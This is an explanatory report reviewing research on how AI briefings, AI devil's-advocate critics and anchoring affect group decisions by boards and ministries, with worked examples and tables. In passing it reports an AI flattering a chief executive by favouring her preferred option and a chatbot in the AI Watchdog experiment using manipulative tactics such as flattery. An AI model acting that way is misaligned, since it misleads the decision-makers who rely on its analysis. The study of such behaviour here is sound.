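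A leadership team whose members have all read the same AI briefing may be more like the groups choosing a city, since the briefing gives everyone the same initial favourite, so it would be risky to expect the hiring result to apply to them. The participants in both experiments were also strangers who met once, by text. Córdova and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with professionals at one company, in which teams developing product ideas with an AI teammate did not do significantly better than teams without one.

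### When one member has less power

An AI critic seems most useful where a junior person is afraid to speak. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposed an AI system that plays devil's advocate to bring minority views into a discussion, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) looked at AI critics in groups with unequal power. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) then compared two ways of helping the junior member.

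The experiment placed 96 people in South Korea, with an average age of 27, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Roles were assigned at random, but the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group discussed by text which employee to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

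Every group made one decision without AI and the other with it. In half the groups, an AI system posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, the junior could also write to the system privately. The system then reworded the junior's objection and posted it as its own, among its other counterarguments. The seniors did not know about this feature, so they could not tell that anyone in the group disagreed.

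The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. For feeling marginalised, a lower score is better.

| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also passed on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors feel less isolated but no safer. One junior said she no longer felt like the only one who stood out when the AI disagreed too. Passing on juniors' views was meant to protect them, but it made things worse on all three measures.

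Interviews suggest why. Several seniors gave the AI's messages little weight, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who used the private channel therefore saw colleagues ignore her argument and could not defend it without revealing that it was hers. Some juniors also disliked the AI's rewording or found it hard to wait for its next turn. One wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

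Juniors had little influence in either version, and the final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. An AI critic can therefore make a junior happier with a process in which she still has little say. The tasks had no right answer, so this doesn't show that the groups decided badly. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because each version had only 12 juniors and the hierarchy lasted under two hours. Juniors in real teams also have more to lose than the small bonus at stake in the experiment.

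A chair could still use the more successful version by asking for the AI's objections first and then asking whether anyone shares them. An official who says "the second point worries me too" takes a smaller risk than one who raises it alone, and she can explain it in her own words. Even if the secret channel had worked, it would be hard to use in a ministry, because seniors who learned of it might suspect the junior of writing every AI objection.

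### Ritual, shared blind spots and slant

An AI critic's objections can easily become a ritual. When the critic in the reoffending experiment repeated itself, some groups decided to ignore it, and others mocked it for asking about information they did not have. Newer models may repeat themselves less, but a team that gets three objections to every proposal can still learn to ignore them. It may also feel safer for having consulted the critic. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* lists poor timing as a main limitation of such systems, because they cannot fully follow a live discussion. The scoring system in the hiring experiment is one remedy. A simpler one is for the chair to ask which objection would change the decision if it were true, and have someone check it.

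A critic that runs on the same model as the briefing is likely to miss some of the same errors. None of these experiments tested this. RiskComp was a simple prediction program and its critic was a language model, while the other groups received no AI recommendation. Suppose the depot briefing uses an outdated price index because the model treats it as current. A critic on the same model may challenge the traffic forecast, the site and the timetable, but not the index. The team then answers all three objections and becomes more confident without having corrected the error.

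Using another provider's model as the critic helps only partly, because leading models' errors are correlated. The critic also needs its own sources, or it will probably accept a planted cost figure. Chiang and colleagues suggest that their critic might have done better on unfamiliar defendants if it had known what data RiskComp was trained on. By the same reasoning, an office could tell the critic which documents the briefing used and how old they are.

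AI systems can be more persuasive than expert humans, so a biased AI critic could do more damage than a dull one. It could sway a decision without recommending anything. In the hiring experiment, the system chose which rival candidate to promote whenever it objected. If a critic reviewing a contract award kept choosing the same bidder as the rival, its objections would favour that bidder. Officials could remove the bidders' names, ask for the strongest objections to each bid in a separate session, and compare how serious the objections are. This would expose favouritism towards a name, but not towards a feature that only one bid has.

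### Letting the AI question but not recommend

One proposal is to let an AI system ask leaders questions but never tell them what to choose. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares AI that supports a person's own reasoning with the more common kind that recommends an answer. The attraction of using only questions is that leaders have no recommendation to accept without checking and have to produce the reasons themselves.

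There is little direct evidence for such a rule. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) identifies 17 roles for language models in 113 papers on decision-making, and notes that many proposals for new roles don't compare them with other approaches. The group experiments are also inconclusive. The facilitator in the city task never favoured an option, and decisions did not improve. The facilitator in the hiring task gave strong reasons for rival candidates, which would have broken a strict version of the rule.

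The rule also has a drawback, because an AI system that only asks questions cannot supply an answer the team lacks. If the directors collectively hold the relevant facts, as in a hidden profile, questions may be enough to bring them out. If nobody in the room can estimate the cost of a tunnel, questions will not help much, and the team needs an estimate from another source.

Questions can be slanted too. In one group, the critic of RiskComp opened by asking whether the system was biased against Black defendants. The suspicion was justified, but the critic had seen only the defendant's details and RiskComp's prediction, and the same question could have discredited a sound system. Similarly, the question "Have you considered how often depots run over budget?" will make a minister more doubtful about the depot, especially if nobody asks the same about the alternatives. A team that adopts the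 rule should therefore have the AI ask the same questions about every option, including doing nothing.

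## What does a shared AI briefing do to a group's discussion?

When everyone has read the same briefing, the group tends to focus on it and give less attention to facts that only one person knows. Members' opinions also move closer together, whether or not the briefing is right. Most of the evidence comes from groups that had no AI. The few experiments that gave a whole group the same AI advice had mixed results on whether discussion protects people from errors in that advice. In the best field trial, a shared AI score improved decisions.

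### Why groups talk about what everyone knows

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Researchers later used this type of task to test AI facilitators. In the 1985 study, groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. When every member read everything, 83 percent of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. These groups still had all the facts between them, but only 24 percent chose A in one version and 12 percent in another.

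Facts that more people know are more likely to come up, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of five directors independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one director knows has a 30 percent chance of coming up, while a fact that all five know has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵).

Common information also affects people before the meeting starts. In *The Common Knowledge Effect* (1993), Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie had groups of three predict students' course grades from several clues, and gave each clue to one, two or all three members. The more members who had a clue beforehand, the more it influenced the group's prediction. This was mainly because the clue had shaped each member's own judgment before the discussion, and mentioning it during the discussion added little. A chair may therefore not achieve much by only making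 sure that someone mentions a fact few members knew.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned two standard deviations more common information than unique information. Groups with a hidden profile, whose members had to combine their unique information to identify the best option, were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that shared more of their unique information tended to make better decisions.

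These experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones pointed to the wrong answer. In most real meetings, the shared facts probably point roughly the right way. The participants were also mostly students who had not worked together before, whereas a finance director knows that the operations director has facts she lacks and can ask for them.

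### How a briefing changes a board's judgment

Suppose a company's five directors are considering whether to buy a smaller rival, and all of them read the same AI briefing on the rival's accounts, market and debts. One director has also heard that the rival's chief engineer is about to leave, which the AI system could not have known. All five can discuss the debts, but only she can bring up the engineer's departure, and by the time she does, the other four have formed a view without knowing about it.

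Board papers written by people have the same effect. AI may extend it to boards that have no common paper, because directors who once relied on separate advisers can now all ask the same chatbot. A common briefing can also spread one person's preference. If the chief executive's office words the question in a way that suggests she favours the purchase, the AI may favour it too in order to please her, and the other directors will receive its answer as what looks like neutral analysis.

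The formula for bias and noise shows why the resulting agreement can be harmful. Suppose five directors estimate a rival's profit next year, in millions. When they judge separately, their estimates have a bias of 2 and noise of 6, so a typical director's mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. Averaging the five estimates leaves the bias unchanged but divides the squared noise by five, so the mean squared error of the average is 4 + 36 ÷ 5 = 11.2. The table compares this with the errors under two briefings that slant the estimates by different amounts.

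| | Bias | Noise | Squared error of one director | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging separately | 2 | 6 | 40 | 11.2 |
| After a strongly slanted briefing | 7 | 1 | 50 | 49.2 |
| After a mildly slanted briefing | 5 | 1 | 26 | 25.2 |

The strongly slanted briefing makes each director somewhat worse, but it makes the board's average more than four times worse, because the directors now agree closely and averaging removes almost none of their error. The mildly slanted briefing is harder to detect. It makes every director more accurate, so each could truthfully report that it helped her, but it more than doubles the error of their average.

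The calculation assumes that the noise is independent between directors. (In the depot example, averaging removed all the scatter because the bias was the average error of those five estimates. Here it is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates of a very large number of directors.) If the directors' noise was already correlated at 0.5, perhaps because they talk to the same bankers, the average before the briefing would have an error of 25.6 instead of 11.2. The strongly slanted briefing would still nearly double that error, but the mildly slanted one would make almost no difference. A common briefing therefore does less damage to the average estimate of a board whose members already think alike.

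### Groups that received the same AI advice

An early experiment found that groups followed AI advice more than individuals did, whether the advice was right or wrong. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the researchers used again in their later experiment on AI devil's advocates. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed each case by text until they agreed. The table gives average percentages.

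| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 60 | 73 |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 53 | 68 |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 37 | 24 |
| Decided correctly | 55.3 | 57.8 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right on only 57 percent of the cases in the pool, so the harm from following its wrong advice roughly cancelled the benefit of following its right advice. With an adviser that was right 90 percent of the time, the same change in reliance would have raised accuracy by about 10 points. Greater reliance by groups is therefore a problem mainly when the advice is poor or someone has tampered with it.

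The chat logs suggest that the AI gained influence when some groups opened by saying whether they agreed with its prediction and others used it to break a deadlock. One member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". A board could easily do the same late in a long meeting. Majority voting alone may also explain some of the increase. If each of three people independently sides with the AI 60 percent of the time, the majority will side with it about 65 percent of the time.

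Groups whose members had started with different ways of judging defendants relied on the AI less but were no more accurate. Chiang and colleagues compared groups with individuals and had no groups without AI, so they could not measure whether the shared prediction improved or worsened group decisions.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for wrong advice in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Forty-six Italian master's students answered 19 logic puzzles, either alone or in groups of four, with a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. Everyone first answered privately. Groups abandoned a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one less often than individuals did. They finished with 75 to 79 percent correct, compared with 69 percent for individuals and 68 percent for the chatbot. The experiment was very small, however, with six groups according to the paper's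 description, although some of its figures imply seven.

The type of question may explain the disagreement. A student who solves a logic puzzle can prove the answer to her colleagues, whereas nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. If so, discussion should protect a board fairly well against a misread table, which one member can point out, but much less against an optimistic forecast. The private first answers may also have helped.

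### A field trial with real teams

The best evidence comes from child protection workers in Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. One member, usually the supervisor, typically read the score aloud after the team heard the new allegation. The team then deliberated until everyone agreed.

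The trial followed 4,681 children for up to 17 months. Children whose families had been eligible for a score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant.

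The workers apparently still used their own knowledge when they shared a score. Their notes suggest that with the score they talked more about things it did not capture, such as family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the workers the effort of piecing together a family's history. The workers also knew that the score did not take the new allegation into account, and their training included cases in which following the score would have been a mistake.

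A board briefing probably affects discussion differently from this score, because it presents the whole case, including the arguments, and may appear complete when it isn't. The score gives no reasons, so the team still has to discuss the case. The trial also tested a useful predictor, not a slanted one. Still, it shows that shared AI input need not dominate a discussion, at least when professionals understand its limits and have information of their own.

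No published experiment appears to have given an AI briefing to a real board or cabinet and scored the resulting decisions. Companies have claimed to put AI systems on their boards, but these claims are weak evidence. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) mentions, as background, a Hong Kong investment firm that announced an AI board member in 2014. Later reports revealed that the system was only an observer.

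Zheng and colleagues gave an AI system an equal vote in ranking essays alongside pairs of English teachers. The ten pairs valued its opinion, but the AI remained secondary because it couldn't fully follow the discussion or build on what others said. Newer systems would probably do better and might therefore have more influence.

### Does AI make people's views more alike?

The largest experiment with professionals found that AI improved their work and also made specialists' proposals more alike. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 field experiment in which 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing a solution, such as a new product or package, to a real problem in their business unit. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs that combined a research specialist with a commercial one. The researchers randomly gave half of the individuals and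 half of the pairs a chatbot based on GPT-4. Expert evaluators then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. The difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance. But pairs with AI had about a 15 percent chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 6 percent for individuals without AI. Participants who used AI also felt more enthusiastic, so a company would have good reasons to keep using it.

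Research specialists working alone without AI proposed more technical solutions, and commercial specialists proposed more market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. Pairs without AI tended to make either technical or commercial proposals, probably depending on which member dominated, while the proposals of pairs with AI were more often in between.

This balance is probably an improvement for product development. A board may need the differences, because it includes a finance director and an operations director so that each will notice what the other misses. But the evidence of similarity comes from a single scale, from commercial to technical, and two proposals in the middle of it can still be completely different. *The Cybernetic Teammate* also found that the gap in quality between the best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI, but this doesn't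 show how much their content overlapped.

*Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) measured content more directly. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but those stories resembled one another more than stories written without AI. Short stories differ greatly from board decisions, but the mechanism could well be the same, since many people are drawing on one source.

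AI can broaden each person's thinking even as it makes a group more uniform. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) asked 29 people whether a company should disclose a product defect. Those required to use AI considered an average of 2.3 kinds of perspective, such as legal or technical ones, compared with 0.9 among those not allowed to use it. The AI users did not raise reliably more arguments against their own position. The study is very small, and Choi recruited each group separately instead of assigning people at random. Choi also didn't measure whether the AI users all added the same perspectives. If five directors each add the same legal point, the board gains only one point, even though each director has thought more broadly.

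The Procter & Gamble employees who used AI were also worse at choosing among their own ideas, a task that matters to boards. Everyone first produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The AI users still ended up with better ideas, because their ideas were better on average. It is unclear why they chose less well, but they may not have consulted the AI when choosing.

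These results come from people who each used the AI in their own session, not from a group that read the same briefing. The experiment did not randomly assign the most senior staff, and the two people in most pairs hardly knew each other. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School, which partly funded the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant to the company.

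### The case for a common briefing

Shared information helps a group whose members would otherwise know little. The students who all read the full facts about the candidates did far better than those who were each given only some of them. If the five directors know little about the rival's industry, they might start with a bias of 8 and a noise of 6, which gives their average a squared error of 71.2. A sound briefing that leaves them with a bias of 2 and a noise of 1 reduces it to 4.2. The directors then agree because they are better informed, but the agreement produced by a slanted briefing would look the same.

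A common briefing can also reduce inequality between members. In a cabinet, the finance minister may have hundreds of analysts while the culture minister has a handful, and a good briefing lets the culture minister question the finance ministry's figures. The Procter & Gamble results support this to some extent. Among employees who rarely worked on new products, those working alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations above those working alone without it, while pairing up without AI hardly helped. The weakest performers in Natali and colleagues' experiment also improved most after seeing the AI's answers. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly at first have more room to improve and have often been unlucky.

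The time saved is less well documented. Grimon and Mills cite a trial at another child protection agency, which found that a similar risk score slightly reduced discussion time. A board that spends less time establishing the facts could use the time to discuss what the briefing leaves out, or it could end the meeting early.

### Keeping members' own knowledge in the discussion

A team can counter the slant of a shared briefing by giving members different briefings, produced by different AI systems from different sources. If the briefings lean in different directions, averaging the members' judgments reduces the effect of their slants. Separate sources also help to expose a planted figure, but errors that the models share will remain. Giving members different facts can also create a hidden profile, in which the best option is apparent only if they pool what they know. It would be safer to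 give everyone the same checked facts and vary only the analysis, or to collect separate numerical estimates and average them.

A simpler approach is to keep one briefing and ask each director to write down, before the meeting, one or two relevant facts that it lacks. The chair can put these on the agenda ahead of the recommendation. In the example, the board would hear about the chief engineer first. This takes a few minutes and directly addresses the main weakness of common information. It can also expose an unintended error or a planted figure if one director has first-hand knowledge, but it can't correct a slant on a subject that no director knows about.

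The AI facilitator drew out more facts without improving the choice of city, so getting the facts into the open isn't enough. The chair should also ask how each new fact changes the estimate or the ranking of the options. The briefing could help by listing what its author did not examine, so the group knows what is missing, as the social workers knew that their score ignored the new allegation.

AI could also help members prepare without giving them all the same content. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a chatbot that guided people's reflection before a discussion without steering them towards a view, in an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. On a standard index of the quality of deliberation, groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups with no preparation, and 0.27 higher than groups whose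 members had reflected unaided. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. A better discussion doesn't guarantee a better decision. A leadership team could use a chatbot this way to ask each director what she knows that the briefing omits.

Treating similar AI-assisted views as one source is the simplest remedy, though it only stops a board from becoming too confident. If four directors favour the purchase and all cite the briefing, the chair should count that as one argument. This may be hard to do, because colleagues who repeat the same briefing may sway directors much as unanimous AI advisers swayed the participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.

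To apply this rule, the chair can ask each supporter, "What makes you think so, apart from the briefing?" Directors who agree with the briefing may have reached that view independently, for example by checking the rival's accounts. A director who has spoken to the rival's customers has added a source, but restating the briefing's market forecast doesn't add one. The rule would undervalue a correct briefing, because it doesn't count the people the briefing persuaded as further evidence, but the board can still accept the briefing's conclusion after checking the evidence.

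For most decisions, asking for missing facts and discounting repeated arguments seem the best first steps, because neither requires a second briefing. Separate briefings make more sense for a large purchase that would be hard to reverse. No experiment has compared these remedies on a real board, so this ranking is based on how common information affects discussion and how much effort each remedy takes.

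## Should leaders judge first and deliberate without the AI?

Leaders should usually write down their own view of an important decision before they see the AI's, so that they have a record of their judgment before the AI could influence it. Doing so protects the final decision less than one might expect, because people who have already judged a case still move towards wrong advice. The case for keeping AI out of the final discussion is more mixed, since AI seems to help some discussions.

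People often merge three practices that have different purposes. Writing down a view before seeing the AI's answer gives the team something to compare it with. Holding a separate session for the AI's input gives members time to check it before they have to decide. Keeping AI out of the final discussion stops anyone from settling an argument by asking the chatbot. A team can adopt one without the others. For example, a minister could write down her own estimate of a rail depot's cost before seeing the AI's, but still allow a chatbot in the final discussion.

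### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives and to judge by adjusting from it. A minister who first reads that a depot will cost 48 million may wonder whether that is too low and settle on 52 million. If she had started from the tender documents, she might have arrived at 60 million.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) points out that public bodies often show officials the AI's answer first. In Catalonia's prisons, the RisCanvi system rates each inmate's risk of reoffending, and an official confirms or changes the rating. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only about 18 percent of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures are consistent with anchoring but don't prove it, because officials may have good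 reason to accept most of the low-risk ratings.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing an AI's rating. They had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the last. About half the participants gave their own verdict (high, medium or low probability of guilt) before they saw the AI's rating, then confirmed or changed their verdict. The others saw the AI's rating before giving their own verdict. The table shows the percentage of participants whose own verdicts matched the evidence.

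| | Own verdict before seeing the AI's rating | Own verdict after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the case where the AI was wrong | 66.2 | 36.8 |
| Right on both cases where the AI was right | 35.1 | 63.2 |

Judging first kept the AI's wrong rating from influencing people's verdicts, but only until they saw it. When asked to confirm or change that rating, 43.2 percent of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 percent of those who had not. This difference could be chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium", so the bad advice mostly made people unsure.

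A leadership team could benefit more from the practice than these individuals did, because it can keep the first verdicts and review them later. If a director has changed her verdict from "low" to "medium", the chair can ask what she learned from the AI.

The AI's rating influenced people even when the other evidence was very clear. In a second experiment, with 260 people, all the witness statements in a case pointed the same way. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI's rating suggested guilt, people who had seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not.

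### Does making people think first help?

The best-known test of answering before seeing an AI's advice is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, which predates ChatGPT. It examined "cognitive forcing", any design that interrupts a quick judgment and makes people think. The 199 online workers in the analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient on three-quarters of the questions.

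Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to answer the question, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table combines those three forcing designs and shows the percentage of questions on which people found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

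With forcing, people accepted 48 percent of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 64 percent without it. But people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong, and forcing made no real difference to overall accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a compulsory pause.

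The two rows of the table together imply a cost. If forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but left the total almost unchanged, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, by about 5 points. If p is the share of questions that the AI gets right, then

average benefit of forcing = 19 × (1 − p) − 5 × p

which is zero when p is about 0.79. With a more accurate AI, forcing would have made these participants slightly worse on average. The estimate is very rough, because a small error in either row would change it a lot. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, whereas a leader may accept a small loss on routine questions to be safer on the one that somebody has tampered with.

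People who commit to an answer may hold on to it for too long. In the judge-advisor experiments, people always answered before they got advice, and they typically moved less than halfway towards the advice, even when the adviser had a good reputation. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. The participants knew that the program was right 68 percent of the time, but changed their own predictions in only a minority of cases. But Agudo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who judged both before and after seeing a risk score were more accurate than those who saw the score before making any judgment or never saw it.

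Recent results are no more encouraging than those from 2021. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessments and later repeated them with AI advice. Their second assessments fell about halfway between their first and the AI's, and time pressure moved them closer to the AI's. Moving halfway may be sensible if the advice is good, but it means the AI can still influence experts who judge first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment published that year by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to correct for biased AI advice in decisions about mental health emergencies.

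Extra effort can also be wasted. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery. Participants without protection followed 71.7 percent of its slanted recommendations. Brief warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7 percent, but when people also had to write a reply to each warning, the researchers detected no benefit. Each version had only 30 participants, and replying to a warning is different from answering before seeing the AI's advice. Still, a form that directors fill in to satisfy the company secretary may help just as little. Chappidi and colleagues note that forcing has made overreliance worse in some studies, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites work in which it mainly helped people who enjoy thinking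 hard.

Committing early may have fewer drawbacks if leaders write their first view privately, as a range with reasons, so that changing it later does not embarrass them. They also need the option of writing "I don't know." In the fourth study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with nothing at stake withheld judgment on 35 percent of questions without AI advice and 1 percent with it. A leader who wrote "I don't know" before opening the briefing has reason to be suspicious if she feels certain ten minutes later.

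Leaders should also keep their first view out of the question they ask the AI. A minister who writes down that she favours the depot and then pastes her note into the chatbot has given it the kind of hint that produces sycophancy. If she keeps the note to herself, she can compare it with the AI's answer, and a surprising difference may alert her to a slant, an unintended error or a planted figure. The note gives no protection if the same planted figure shaped her own estimate, or if an impersonator sent the briefing.

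### Examining the evidence before the suspect

Forensic scientists have a similar rule, called sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the material from the crime scene and writes down its features before she sees the suspect's sample or hears about the suspect. Otherwise, seeing the suspect's clear fingerprint might lead her to find the same ridges in a smudge. Krane and colleagues proposed the procedure for DNA analysis in 2008. In later versions, examiners may revise their notes after seeing the suspect's sample, but must record what they changed.

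Experiments show that even experts need this kind of protection. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints, which the researchers said came from a case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

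*Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used evidence from a real rape case. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Of 17 analysts who examined the same data knowing nothing about the case, only one agreed, while twelve excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive.

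Both experiments are small. They show that context can change an expert's reading, but they do not show that examiners who follow the rule reach the truth more often.

Under this rule, an official taking AI advice would read the tender documents and list the main costs and doubts before opening the briefing. She would not have to reach a conclusion, so she would have less to defend afterwards. But people ask for AI briefings because they have no time to read the documents, so she could instead read only the one or two most important, such as the cost schedule.

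### From separate estimates to a group decision

Estimate-talk-estimate extends the practice of judging first to a group. Each member makes a private estimate, the group discusses the differences, and each member makes a second private estimate. The group's answer is the average of the final estimates. The first round shows how much people disagree before a senior member can sway them, and the discussion lets everyone use facts that only one member knew.

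David Gustafson and colleagues (1973), in *A Comparative Study of Differences in Subjective Likelihood Estimates*, found that this sequence produced more accurate probability estimates than working alone, open discussion or exchanging written estimates without talking. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price and then talked to their peers followed nearly the same sequence, and their forecasts improved. But that result comes from a single share price, and talking can also spread a mistake.

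*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposed the mediating assessments protocol for decisions with several parts. A board agrees in advance on the few aspects that matter most, then has people assess each one on facts, as independently of the other aspects as possible. Directors discuss and rate the aspects one at a time and hold back any opinion on the whole decision until they have rated them all. They may then use their intuition.

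Suppose the five directors considering whether to buy a smaller rival follow this protocol. They choose to assess the rival's finances, its market position, its technology and how easily the two companies would combine. On Monday each director reads the main documents and privately scores all four aspects from 0 to 100, where 60 means better than 60 percent of comparable takeovers. Nobody says whether they favour the purchase.

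On Wednesday, the chair shows the directors one another's scores and then the AI's. They discuss each aspect in turn and score it again in private.

| Aspect | Directors' first scores | Average | AI's score | Average after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 60, 65, 70, 70, 75 | 68 | 40 | 46 |
| Market position | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| Technology | 30, 60, 65, 70, 75 | 60 | 70 | 43 |
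| Ease of combining | 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 | 45 | 75 | 45 |

The AI is right about the finances. It found a note in the accounts about a large loan due next year, which all five directors had missed, and the finance director confirms it. It is wrong about how easily the companies would combine, because it assumed they use the same ordering software. The operations director knows the rival replaced its software last year, so the directors keep their lower score. On technology, the director who gave 30 explains that the chief engineer is about to leave, and her colleagues lower their scores.

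On Friday the directors close the chatbot and discuss the purchase as a whole. They don't just add up the scores, because the loan might rule out the deal or only justify a lower price.

If the directors had read the AI's scores first and moved their own halfway towards them, their average for ease of combining would have been 60 instead of 45. The one low score for technology would have been 50, with the next lowest at 65, so the chair would have had less reason to ask about it. Their average for finances would have improved from 68 to 54. Reading the AI's scores first can therefore improve a score, but it makes the directors' own knowledge harder to see.

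The separate session on Wednesday also gives someone time to check the loan and the software before the final discussion. This matters because time pressure made the pathology experts rely more on the AI.

The protocol is based on the logic of structured job interviews, but the evidence for those interviews is much stronger than the evidence for using the protocol in takeovers. A board should also keep the list of aspects short, because each extra rating is another chance to be inconsistent.

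### Using a chatbot to prepare for the discussion

AI can also help people think before a meeting without telling them what to conclude. Researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT designed the reflection chatbot in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026) for this purpose. In their experiment, everyone first read a short neutral summary of a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some talked to the chatbot, some answered reflection questions in writing on their own, and others watched an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

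The chatbot's instructions were to stay neutral and keep its messages to two or three sentences. It asked people what they thought, which of their beliefs were facts and which were assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. If someone wanted a fact, it suggested they look it up themselves.

The researchers scored discussions higher when participants justified their positions, respected counterarguments and looked for agreement. Groups that used the chatbot scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, which means that about 62 percent of them beat the median video group. The gain was 0.38 in groups whose members held opposing views. Groups whose members already agreed did not measurably benefit, so the chatbot is unlikely to help a board that unanimously supports a wrong decision.

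Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did, even though the exercise had asked them to consider the other side. Leaders who judge first may likewise talk themselves into a stronger view when they list their reasons.

The policies had no right answer, so the scores measure only the quality of the discussion. The language model that scored the messages had also acted as the chatbot, so it may give higher scores to the style of argument it encourages. The researchers checked its scores against another Google model and a sample of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

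Directors who prepare this way should write down their first view before they open the chatbot. About 30 percent of the people who used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy while reflecting, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by about the same amount in every condition, so there is no sign that the chatbot pushed people further than talking to one another did. But this chatbot had special instructions, and an ordinary one is much more likely to offer an answer.

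### What changes when the AI only raises a flag

An AI system can point to something that deserves attention without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe in Knowledge at Wharton an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. At critical moments in some games, an AI system showed players the best move. In a second set of games it told them only that the moment was critical, and in a third it gave no help.

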